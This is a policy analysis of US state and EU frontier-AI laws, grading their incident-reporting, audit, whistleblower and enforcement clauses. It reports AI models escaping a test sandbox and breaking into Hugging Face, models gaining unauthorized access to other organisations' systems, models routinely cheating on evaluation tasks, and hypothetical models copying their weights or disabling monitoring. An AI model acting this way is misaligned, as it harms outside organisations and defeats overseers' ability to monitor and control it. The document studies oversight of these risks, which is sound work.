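Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face called for more regulation at first, according to Kahn and Forlini. On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53, which it had supported only after Governor Newsom signed it. The Next Web describes OpenAI as the first major AI company to seek changes to the act.

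OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation. It wanted developers to be required to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

Because OpenAI's definition uses the word "could", an incident would qualify before anyone was harmed. The proposal would also close the gap for models that have not finished training. But the definition closely fits the Hugging Face breach and covers little else. It would not cover a model that copied its own weights to an outside server without touching anyone's data, or one that sabotaged its developer's safety research. An attack that shut down a power station might also fall outside it if no confidential information was at risk. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group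 Encode, found OpenAI's enthusiasm for SB 53 "a little funny" given its past conduct, but welcomed the proposal. He wrote that policymakers still find it novel that a model can be dangerous before its release, and that it helps when OpenAI tells them so.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered the law strong, though he regarded the work as unfinished. Pho reported that by September Wiener thought Newsom should have chosen the original draft, SB 1047. On incident reporting, the older bill looks better. It would have required a report within 72 hours of an incident that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, for example because a model acted on its own in ways no user had requested. The incident did not have to involve injury or deception. A company could still have disputed whether the breach raised the risk.

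OpenAI's request came ten days before the legislative session ended on 31 August, and no amendment to the reporting clause appears to have passed. Newsom issued an order on AI in September, but an order can't change a definition in a statute. In late October, legislators questioned AI executives at a committee hearing and called for new rules (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* also lists the triage of incident information among the state's open questions.

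### Possible repairs and their costs

Arnold and Llerena would require reports of stolen weights and loss of control even when they cause no harm. They would also drop deception as a necessary condition, and would base the duty to report on whether an event is likely to change what the government or the public understands about the risks. Unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of a company's safeguards could all qualify.

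The main problem with requiring companies to report every time a model gets around a restriction is the number of reports. METR has found that models routinely try to cheat on its hardest tasks. Suppose a company runs a million automated tests a month and a model gets around a restriction in one of every 10,000. That company alone would file 100 reports a month, and a small state office could easily miss the one that mattered. Companies could instead report minor events in periodic batches, and report immediately only when a model reaches an outside system or somebody takes its weights. Arnold and Llerena similarly suggest slower deadlines for most events, and a brief initial notice when writing a full report would distract staff from containing the problem.

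**Reporting rules should cover unreleased models more fully.** Companies' strongest models are usually internal, sometimes with fewer safeguards than the public versions. SB 53 already covers incidents from internal use, so the main gaps are models still in training and the narrow list of reportable events. Wider coverage could discourage testing, because a company that tests more thoroughly will find more incidents to report. Arnold and Llerena propose minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that a company can't avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them. Reports on unreleased models would also contain trade secrets and perhaps details useful to attackers, so the agencies receiving them would need good security.

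Legislatures could give an agency power to write rules, so that it could update the list of reportable events each year without new legislation and ask the questions that a "short and plain statement" leaves unanswered. For the Hugging Face breach, Arnold and Llerena want to know how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions the models had, how long OpenAI took to notice, whether there had been earlier warnings, and how quickly the company alerted those affected. They would also give the agency investigative powers, because officials often can't know what to ask until after a serious event.

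Companies would bear the cost of duties that change more often, and an agency without technical staff might write bad rules. New York will be the first test, because from 1 January 2027 the act allows the state's office to "consider" additional reporting requirements. That probably lets the office ask for more detail about a critical safety incident. If it demanded reports of events outside the statutory definition, a company might sue, arguing that only the legislature can widen the duty.

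More reports would do little good if the agency receiving them could not act on them. Arnold and Llerena want states to share reports with the federal government, which has more expertise in national security, and with companies exposed to the same weaknesses. This is one of the easiest fixes, because companies have already done most of the work by the time they file a report.

### Grades

The July 2026 breach lowers the pathway grade for the three states from 2 to 1. Grading the state reporting clauses as direct was reasonable before then, because the deception clause seemed likely to give early warning of a model escaping control. The breach was a strong test of this, since models escaped, attacked another company and alarmed specialists, but the state concluded that the clause did not apply. Nearly everything else in the definition becomes reportable only after somebody has been hurt,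 when the information will often come too late.

| Clause | Grades before the breach | Score before (range) | Grades after the breach | Score after (range) | Score today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports, California | 2, 2, 1, 1, 2 | 0.47 (0.20–0.62) | 1, 2, 1, 1, 2 | 0.24 (0.20–0.62) | 0.24 |
| Incident reports, New York | 2, 2, 1, 1, 2 | 0.47 (0.20–0.56) | 1, 2, 1, 1, 2 | 0.24 (0.20–0.56) | 0 |
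| Incident reports, Illinois | 2, 2, 1, 1, 2 | 0.47 (0.20–0.69) | 1, 2, 1, 1, 2 | 0.24 (0.20–0.69) | 0 |
| Serious-incident reports, EU | 2, 2, 1, 2, 3 | 0.62 (0.52–0.76) | 2, 2, 1, 2, 3 | 0.62 (0.26–0.76) | 0.62 |

The grades are in the order pathway, coverage, demand, checkability and sanction. The states' ranges stay the same because a sceptic could already call the pathway indirect based on the text, and an optimist can still expect a clearer case of deception to lead to a report. Sanction gets a 2 because the fines are capped at fixed amounts. The cap is $1 million per violation in California. In New York and Illinois, it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

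Illinois's audits do not raise its central grade, because the audit clause in the Illinois General Assembly's text covers the section on frameworks and related duties, and incident reporting is in another section. An auditor checking how a company identifies incidents might still find one it failed to report, so the high score uses a checkability grade of 3.

If the states required reports of thefts and escapes that injure nobody, their scores would return to 0.47. The EU's central score stays at 0.62 because the Code already requires reports of serious cyberattacks and stolen weights, even when nobody is injured. Its low score drops by half because the Commission may conclude that the Act does not cover models that escape during a test.

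## Who outside the company checks, and can employees speak up?

A frontier developer writes its own safety plan and decides whether an event was a critical safety incident. A careless or dishonest company could therefore break its duties for years unless an insider told the authorities. Illinois will require yearly outside audits, and California, Illinois and the EU protect people inside a company who report danger or wrongdoing.

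### The Illinois audit

Illinois requires a large frontier developer to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require third-party audits of AI models.

The audit covers only the section of the act that requires companies to write and follow a safety framework, publish transparency reports, send the state summaries of internal-use risk, and avoid false statements. It does not cover the duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers, which are in other sections. The auditor must state whether the company has "substantially complied", list any material deviations with the company's reasons for them, and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the company's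 internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff the authority to carry out the framework.

The act does not define substantial compliance. Suppose a framework requires a full biological-weapons evaluation before every release, and the company did one for nine of its ten models but skipped the strongest. It complied 90% of the time, but the one lapse mattered more than the nine evaluations it completed. The auditor would have to list the lapse as a material deviation, and could still conclude that the company had substantially complied.

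The Illinois act sets three conditions on the choice of auditor: neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, the fee may not depend on the result, and the auditor must have shown competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. A large accounting firm that had hired a few such specialists would probably qualify. The developer still picks and pays the auditor, and can pick a different one the next year. The act also doesn't clearly stop a firm from auditing safety processes it helped design, although the report must disclose conflicts of interest.

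The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents. The company may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state emergency agency and the attorney general. The company may redact the same kinds of material that it may redact from a framework. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. But the act exempts unredacted copies "in the possession of" the state from public-records requests, which suggests that the drafters expected officials to obtain some.

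A company that skips the audit faces the act's usual fines. There is no fine for a bad result, but there is one for breaking the framework, so a critical report could give the attorney general grounds to sue. The act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, and the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

### What an audit against a company's own plan can catch

An auditor with access to internal records could find that a company skipped a test it had promised, released a model before the responsible executive approved it, or gave more people access to model weights than its security policy allows. The auditor could also compare a published risk summary with the underlying results. Outsiders who have only the published documents can't make these checks.

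*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, supports the Illinois law but calls its audit relatively modest, because the auditor checks compliance and does not evaluate the model or the adequacy of its safeguards. It adds that some companies' commitments are too vague to audit at all, and quotes one that reads "we may also solicit external expert input", which a company could keep without soliciting any.

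Audits may therefore strengthen companies' existing reasons to write vague frameworks. The published report partly offsets this, because an auditor can record that a commitment could not be tested. Audits can also come too late, since a company can train, use and replace several models in a year, and finding a lapse months later cannot prevent harm the lapse has already caused.

### Audit duties that other states dropped

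California has twice come close to requiring audits. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, included third-party auditing. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) amended SB 53 to require yearly audits of large developers' compliance with their own safety protocols, following the advice of an expert group Newsom had convened after the veto. The requirement would have begun in 2030 to give what the committee called a nascent industry of auditors time to grow, but it was removed by September. The committee's later analysis lists the removal first among the changes that narrowed the bill in response to opponents.

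According to the NYU center, New York's RAISE Act also began with an audit requirement like the Illinois one, but lost it after months of negotiations in which the industry had heavy influence. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation, cites a report that Governor Hochul sent lawmakers a draft that replaced the whole bill with text copied almost word for word from SB 53. SB 53 no longer had an audit clause by then, so copying it would have removed New York's.

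Illinois kept its audit clause, which Anthropic and OpenAI supported and three technology trade groups opposed. Its audits will start two years before the date California abandoned.

### California's two laws on auditors

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two bills about AI auditing. Neither law requires frontier developers to undergo an audit, so the CBS News headline, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, gives the wrong impression.

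SB 813 creates a state designation for expert auditors, which it calls independent verification organizations. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text. By 1 January 2028 the Government Operations Agency must write the application requirements, the criteria for choosing organizations, and the procedures for suspending them. The agency must consider an applicant's technical staff, its independence from the companies it assesses, and its handling of conflicts of interest. It must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The act sets no date for the first designation.

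The act expressly states that nobody has to hire one of these organizations to develop or operate an AI system. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the act a "voluntary flexible framework". Companies have one legal incentive to take part. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the act is relevant but not conclusive evidence.

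Under AB 1405, only auditors on a state register may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029. This is an audit of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) is stricter about independence than the Illinois act. Auditors may not review their own work, and nobody may look for a job with the company while auditing it. Anyone who held a responsible role in the matter under audit must wait 12 months before auditing it. Reports must describe what the auditor could not assess, including gaps in access. Auditors may not retaliate against their own employees for reporting misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register. Licensed accountants can meet the independence and reporting rules by following their profession's standards.

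These rules will matter for catastrophic risk only if someone commissions an audit. A developer that chose to have its SB 53 compliance audited in 2029 would need a registered auditor. An audit done only for Illinois would probably fall outside the rules, even if it took place in San Francisco, because auditors must list the California laws under which they work.

### Cost, fragmentation and the shortage of auditors

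The trade groups that fought the Illinois bill argued that audits were premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce said much the same about AB 1405. According to Citizen Portal, which covers public meetings, the Chamber's representative warned that a register without clear standards would produce audits of inconsistent quality and "breed distrust". A supporter from the Transparency Coalition replied that businesses could not work without audited financial statements.

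The comparison with accounting is only partly convincing, because financial auditors check accounts against detailed common rules and AI safety has none. That is a strong objection to having auditors judge whether a model is safe, but a much weaker one to the Illinois audit, in which auditors mainly check whether a company did what it said it would do. The NYU center also argues that the delay until 2028 gives auditors time to prepare and that the law will create demand for their skills. That is plausible, but very few organisations now have the necessary expertise, and some of them already work with the companies they would audit.

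The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was building its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). SB 813 partly addresses this objection by directing the agency to follow existing standards where practicable and to accept audits done for similar requirements. Illinois lets a company comply through a federal rule instead, but only if that rule also requires independent audits, as Wilson Sonsini notes. OpenAI supported both California laws while urging Congress to adopt mandatory national safety requirements.

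The cost of the audit itself is small for the companies concerned. If 20 specialists each worked 500 hours at $500 an hour, an audit would cost $5 million. That is 1% of revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold and 0.01% for one with revenue of $50 billion. These figures are illustrative and leave out staff time and the risk that outsiders will leak secrets. Restrictions on copying and note-taking reduce that risk but make the auditor's work harder.

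### What METR could learn about Anthropic

Anthropic has let METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, review its claims about risk. No state law required this. The results give some idea of what auditors will face in Illinois, though METR had to answer the harder question of whether the risk was really low.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined for METR Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing unintended goals. They described their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards. They judged the report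 "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples found only in the internal version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A reviewer who read only the published report could not have found that last problem. But reading a company's own account, even the full version, did not let METR check whether it was complete.

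METR had much better access for its next review. According to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff were getting nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team, and the company cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, and also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

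An Illinois auditor could easily face the same problem. If a framework requires extra precautions above a threshold, the auditor has to know whether the model crossed it to judge whether the company complied. Experts with extensive access may only be able to say that it "plausibly" did, and the act does not specify what an auditor should conclude in that case.

Better access also did not let the public see more of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the important redactions. Readers of the Illinois reports may likewise have to trust an auditor's judgment without seeing the reasons for it.

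Outside review can also make a company search its own records more carefully. In July 2026, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while collecting material to share with METR, staff noticed the scan had missed some transcripts. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Preparing for the review led to this discovery before METR had reported anything, so a yearly audit might have a similar effect even if the auditors themselves found little.

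### Whom the whistleblower rules protect

Employees often know about a problem long before an auditor arrives. The rules differ in whom they protect and what those people may report.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | SB 53 and the Labor Code | General state law; no clause in the RAISE Act | SB 315 | 2019 whistleblower directive, which the AI Act extends to its own breaches |
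| Protected people | Safety staff for reports of catastrophic danger; all employees for breaches of law | Employees and some contractors | Safety staff, for both danger and breaches | Employees, contractors, job applicants, shareholders and relatives |
| What they may report | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of law | Substantial and specific danger to public health or safety; breaches of law | Same as California for safety staff | Breaches of the AI Act |
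| Outside recipients | Attorney General, federal authorities; any agency for breaches | Public bodies | State emergency agency, Attorney General, federal authorities | National authorities, AI Office; the public in limited cases |
| Internal channel | Anonymous, at large developers | Not required by the RAISE Act | Anonymous, at large developers | Required of most employers with 50 or more workers; anonymity varies by country |
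| Remedies | Private lawsuit; fine of up to $10,000 | Private lawsuit | Not specified in the act | Set by national law |

Suppose a model has tried to disable its developer's monitoring, the company has broken no law, and three people believe a catastrophe could follow: a safety researcher, a staff accountant, and a contractor who tests models. California protects the researcher who tells the attorney general. The accountant would have to point to a breach of law, and the contractor has no protection unless a court treats them as an employee. New York's general law would probably cover all three. In the EU, each would have to allege a breach of the AI Act, though failing to reduce systemic risk counts as one. The directive probably would not help someone who worked in San Francisco, where several leading developers have their headquarters.

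California and Illinois define covered employees as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law and AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds the phrase unclear. A broad reading might include everyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might include only part of the safety team. An employee would have to risk their career by speaking up before a court settled which reading applies.

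A large developer that receives a report through its internal channel must give the person who made it monthly updates on the investigation. It must also share reports with its officers and directors every quarter, but not share a report with anyone it accuses. LawAI notes that in California an employee may use the channel in good faith, but is protected from retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause to believe" that there is a danger or a breach. An employee who raised an honest but poorly supported worry, and whose anonymity then failed, might have no retaliation claim.

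The remedies for retaliation are weaker than the duties. In California, an employee fired for reporting can sue for damages and ask a court to order the company to stop, and the employer must then show that it had another reason for the dismissal. But the fine is at most $10,000, a hundredth of the maximum for other breaches of SB 53. Illinois's SB 315 does not list retaliation among the offences that carry a fine, and it creates no right to sue. Employees would have to rely on the state's older Whistleblower Act, which the new act leaves intact. SB 315 also appears to contain a drafting error. It keeps employee reports "made under Section 30" out of public records, but the whistleblower clause is Section 20. A court would probably correct this, but the error might worry an employee deciding whether to come forward.

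None of the state clauses for frontier developers protects someone who goes to the press. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn About Advanced Artificial Intelligence". One of them, William Saunders, told Congress that departing employees stood to lose their equity unless they agreed not to criticise OpenAI. SB 53 bans contracts that stop covered employees from making protected disclosures, so such an agreement should not be able to block a report to the attorney general, but the law would not protect an open letter.

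### Did late amendments weaken California's clause?

The July 2025 version of SB 53 protected every employee of a large developer who reported a catastrophic risk. It also barred developers from silencing the firms that helped them assess such risks, or those firms' employees. Between 2 and 5 September, according to the San Francisco Public Press, legislators replaced dozens of lines and limited the protection to employees in safety roles. Senator Wiener's office told the Public Press that the changes came out of talks with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics. Wiener could not recall many of the details.

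The Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers, and Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, supported early drafts but criticised the result. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. Gandhi said the aim was to balance public safety with companies' fears that staff would use broad protection unfairly and expose trade secrets.

Critics are right to object that contractors and other outsiders lost protection. Outside evaluators are among the people most likely to notice a dangerous ability, and the expert group that Newsom convened had recommended covering contractors and third parties. But the San Francisco Public Press goes too far in stating that the law gives no protection before harm occurs. A covered employee may report a danger that has not yet caused injury, and any employee may report a breach such as a missing framework or a false statement. A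 late change also widened the clause slightly by lowering the threshold for a catastrophic risk from 100 deaths to 50. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits the law for its secure reporting channel and for requiring companies to post notices of employees' rights.

No use of the California channels has become public in the eleven months since they became mandatory. This is weak evidence about how well they work, because the state keeps employee reports confidential and companies have no duty to publish internal ones. The attorney general's first yearly summary of employee reports is due from January 2027 and will contain only anonymised totals.

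### Grades

Every clause below has an indirect pathway in the central score, because an audit reduces risk only if somebody acts on its findings, and no law requires an employee to speak up. LawAI adds that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has not broken the law. The high scores use a direct pathway, because a timely report could reach someone able to stop a release.

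| Clause | Pathway | Coverage | Demand | Checkability | Sanction | Score as written (range) | Score today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly audit, Illinois | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.37 (0.28–0.82) | 0 |
| Verification organizations, California (SB 813) | 1 | 0 | – | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| Registered auditors, California (AB 1405) | 1 | 0 | – | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| Whistleblowers, California | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 (0.22–0.82) | 0.26 |
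| Whistleblowers, Illinois | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 (0–0.69) | 0 |
| Whistleblowers, EU | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.22 (0.22–0.74) | 0.22 |

The Illinois audit already raises the score of the state's framework clause from 0.56 to 0.74, so adding the audit's own score of 0.37 would count it twice. The audit's demand rating is 2 because the auditor measures the company against a plan the company wrote.

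The two California laws score 0 because they don't bind any frontier developer. If the legislature required large developers to hire a designated organization every year, on the same terms as Illinois, that duty would score 0.37 and the score of California's framework clause would rise to 0.74. Most of what the state needs to do this would already be in place.

The whistleblower clauses get the top grade for demand because they ban retaliation outright. Their sanctions get a 1 because even a successful lawsuit by one employee would cost a large developer little. The low score for Illinois is 0 because the act itself attaches no penalty to retaliation. Adding retaliation to the offences that carry a fine would raise the central score to 0.31 and the low score to 0.26. The EU gets a 1 for coverage because staff outside Europe may not be covered. New York has no clause to score, although its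 general law protects more people than California's. Connecticut's clause would probably score about the same as California's because it follows the same template.

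## Which laws let a government stop a model or punish its developer?

An auditor or an employee can show that a developer has broken the rules, but usually only a government can make the developer act. A government can demand information or test a model itself, order the developer to change or withdraw the model, or fine the developer. The power to give orders matters most for catastrophic risk, because a fine comes after the event, and a developer may decide that a fine would cost less than a delay.

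The EU can both stop a model and punish its developer. California, New York and Illinois can fine a developer, but none of their frontier laws lets an official take a model off the market. No federal AI statute lets the US government test or stop a dangerous model or fine its developer, but in June 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

### What the EU can demand and order

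Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model for the documents the Act requires the provider to keep, and for anything else the Commission needs to judge compliance. The request must give a deadline and mention the fines for a false or incomplete answer (European Commission, *Article 91*).

According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can test a model itself when the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. An alert from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts, is one reason to start testing. The office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and it can appoint outside experts to run the tests.

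Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, access can include the model's weights, the computers that host it and every level of access that the company's own employees have. Anthropic voluntarily gave METR similar access in October. The European Commission can also make the company turn off logs of the testers' activity. Otherwise, the company could study the testers' questions and train its next model to answer them well.

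Article 93 contains the power to stop a model. The text in the European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission, where "necessary and appropriate", to request three things:

- that a provider comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU;
- that it mitigate a systemic risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern";
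- that it restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The first item does not mention Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk. If a company neglects those duties, the Commission can request safeguards only after it has evaluated the model, but the text sets no such condition for requesting a withdrawal. A court would probably expect strong evidence before upholding a withdrawal, however, so the Commission is likely to evaluate the model first in either case.

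The Commission can fine a provider that ignores such a request. Before making a request, the Commission may talk to the provider and make any promises the provider offers legally binding. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by offering to change their conduct.

The procedural regulation adds a faster route for urgent risks of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, on a first-look finding that the company has broken the Act. This is the closest thing in any of the four laws to an emergency stop, but its legal basis could be challenged. Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 of the Act do not mention interim measures, so a company could argue that the Commission gave itself a power that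 the legislature had not granted. Article 101 also does not list disobeying an interim order as a ground for a fine, although the infringement that led to the order would be one.

### How large an EU fine can be

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. For a developer with turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion.

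The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the same maximum fine whether a company breaks its duties under the Act, gives false or incomplete information, refuses access to a model or ignores a request under Article 93. Christoph gives a lower maximum, 1% or €7.5 million, for refusing information or access, but the official text does not contain one. The difference matters because a company with something to hide might accept a small fine to keep officials away from its model.

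To fine a company, the Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and must give it at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. When setting the amount, the Commission must take into account any commitments the company made under the Code of Practice. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### What the Commission has done since 2 August

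So far the Commission has asked questions. It has announced no order and no fine.

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* (2026) had already described informal "technical compliance dialogues" as the AI Office's preferred first step, with formal powers reserved for cases where talking is not enough. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, adds in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. By 1 September, more than 30 companies had received requests, mostly about safety and copyright, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

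The October requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' hacks came after the AI Office found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The Commission sent further questions in November, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

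On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. A case would face at least two legal difficulties. The AI Act exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether that exemption covers a failure of risk assessment during internal testing. The hacks also took place before the Commission gained the power to impose fines on 2 August. The Commission might answer that the companies' failure to manage the risk continued after that date, since the five-year limit for fining continuing conduct starts only when the conduct ends.

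A fine is unlikely soon. Christoph points to the Digital Services Act as a precedent. Its duties for the largest online platforms began in August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against X within months, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. Christoph thinks the investigations changed companies' behaviour anyway, because platforms that had treated the law as a formality began to take it seriously.

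Staffing is a more serious limit than speed. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the model evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect. The Code's drafters assumed that at most 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties, which would leave fewer than three people for each. The drafters had asked for 100 people. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain, which recommends that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, and notes that there are even fewer outside experts who could evaluate a frontier model.

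It is not yet clear whether the Commission will use Article 92 against an unwilling company. Before August, OpenAI had given the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic was under pressure to do the same with Claude Mythos. A Commission spokesman told IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, that once its powers began the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos "if needed". The Commission has not announced an evaluation since. Uuk describes an open letter in which Pour Demain and other advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament, and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to go beyond information requests to evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to verify companies' claims about themselves.

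### What the states can do

The three state frontier laws rely on fines that their attorneys general must win in court.

| Law | Who can seek a fine | Maximum | Share of $50 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Attorney General | $1 million per violation | 0.002% |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 0.002%, then 0.006% |
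| SB 315 (Illinois) | Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 0.002%, then 0.006% |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3% |

SB 53 sets penalties according to how serious the violation was, up to $1 million per violation. Several summaries still give a maximum of $10 million, which comes from an earlier draft. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 11 minutes. The state could seek more by counting several violations, for instance one for each model that a company released in breach of its framework, but even ten maximum penalties would equal less than two hours of such a company's revenue.

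A developer would probably worry more about publicity and having to hand internal documents to state lawyers than about the fine. But these pressures are weakest for a company that has already decided to accept a scandal in order to release first.

Members of the public cannot sue under SB 53's penalty clause, so somebody injured by a model would have to rely on ordinary law, such as negligence. The act also does not give the attorney general a way to stop a release. The attorney general might seek an injunction under California's unfair competition law, which covers business practices that break other statutes, but a company that had followed its own weak framework would not have broken any statute.

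New York adds a smaller set of penalties. A large developer must file a disclosure statement with the new office in the Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. This requirement resembles a licence, except that the office does not approve the model. A company that fails to file, or leaves false information uncorrected, can owe $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that large developers must also pay a share of the office's running costs. This could be one of the act's more useful clauses, because an office with its own income can hire technical staff without competing for money from the state's general budget.

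### What legislators removed

California and New York both came close to having stronger powers. California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have imposed shutdown, safety-protocol and cybersecurity duties that SB 53 later dropped. It would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training, and 30% for a later violation. For a training run that cost $350 million, those limits are $35 million and $105 million.

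SB 1047's shutdown duty would have applied only to copies that the developer controlled, not to weights that somebody had already stolen or downloaded. Its value was that it would have made a developer work out how to stop every running copy of a model before it needed to. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security. That is a fair criticism of compute thresholds, but SB 53, which he signed a year later, also uses one.

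New York's original RAISE bill contained the same kind of ban, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The March 2026 amendments deleted the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. In a memorandum quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, Governor Hochul objected that the original would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity".

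She had a point, because no court has decided how much risk of a mass-casualty event is reasonable, so a developer could not have known the limit in advance. But courts routinely apply vague standards of reasonable care to carmakers and drug companies, and the vagueness makes companies cautious. Suppose a developer's tests show that its model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and the company's framework permits the release anyway. Under the original bill, the attorney general could have asked a judge to block the release. Under the final act, the company complies as long as it publishes honest summaries. The original bill's ban would not have prevented OpenAI's models from breaking into Hugging Face, because that happened during a test and not through a release.

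In September 2026, after the summer's incidents, Newsom issued an executive order that revives parts of the bill he vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The order directs state agencies and, like executive orders generally, does not by itself bind developers. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that SB 53, unlike the New York act, gives the state agency in charge no broad power to make rules, so it offers little help in binding them. Agencies could still influence developers in other ways, for example by setting conditions on the AI systems that the state buys.

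### How the federal government withdrew two models

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 tells the national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, as Reddy explains in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. The agencies must then design a framework through which developers can ask whether an unreleased model counts as "covered". Developers who take part give the government access up to 30 days before release. The order also states that it does not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* calls this the most important clause in the order.

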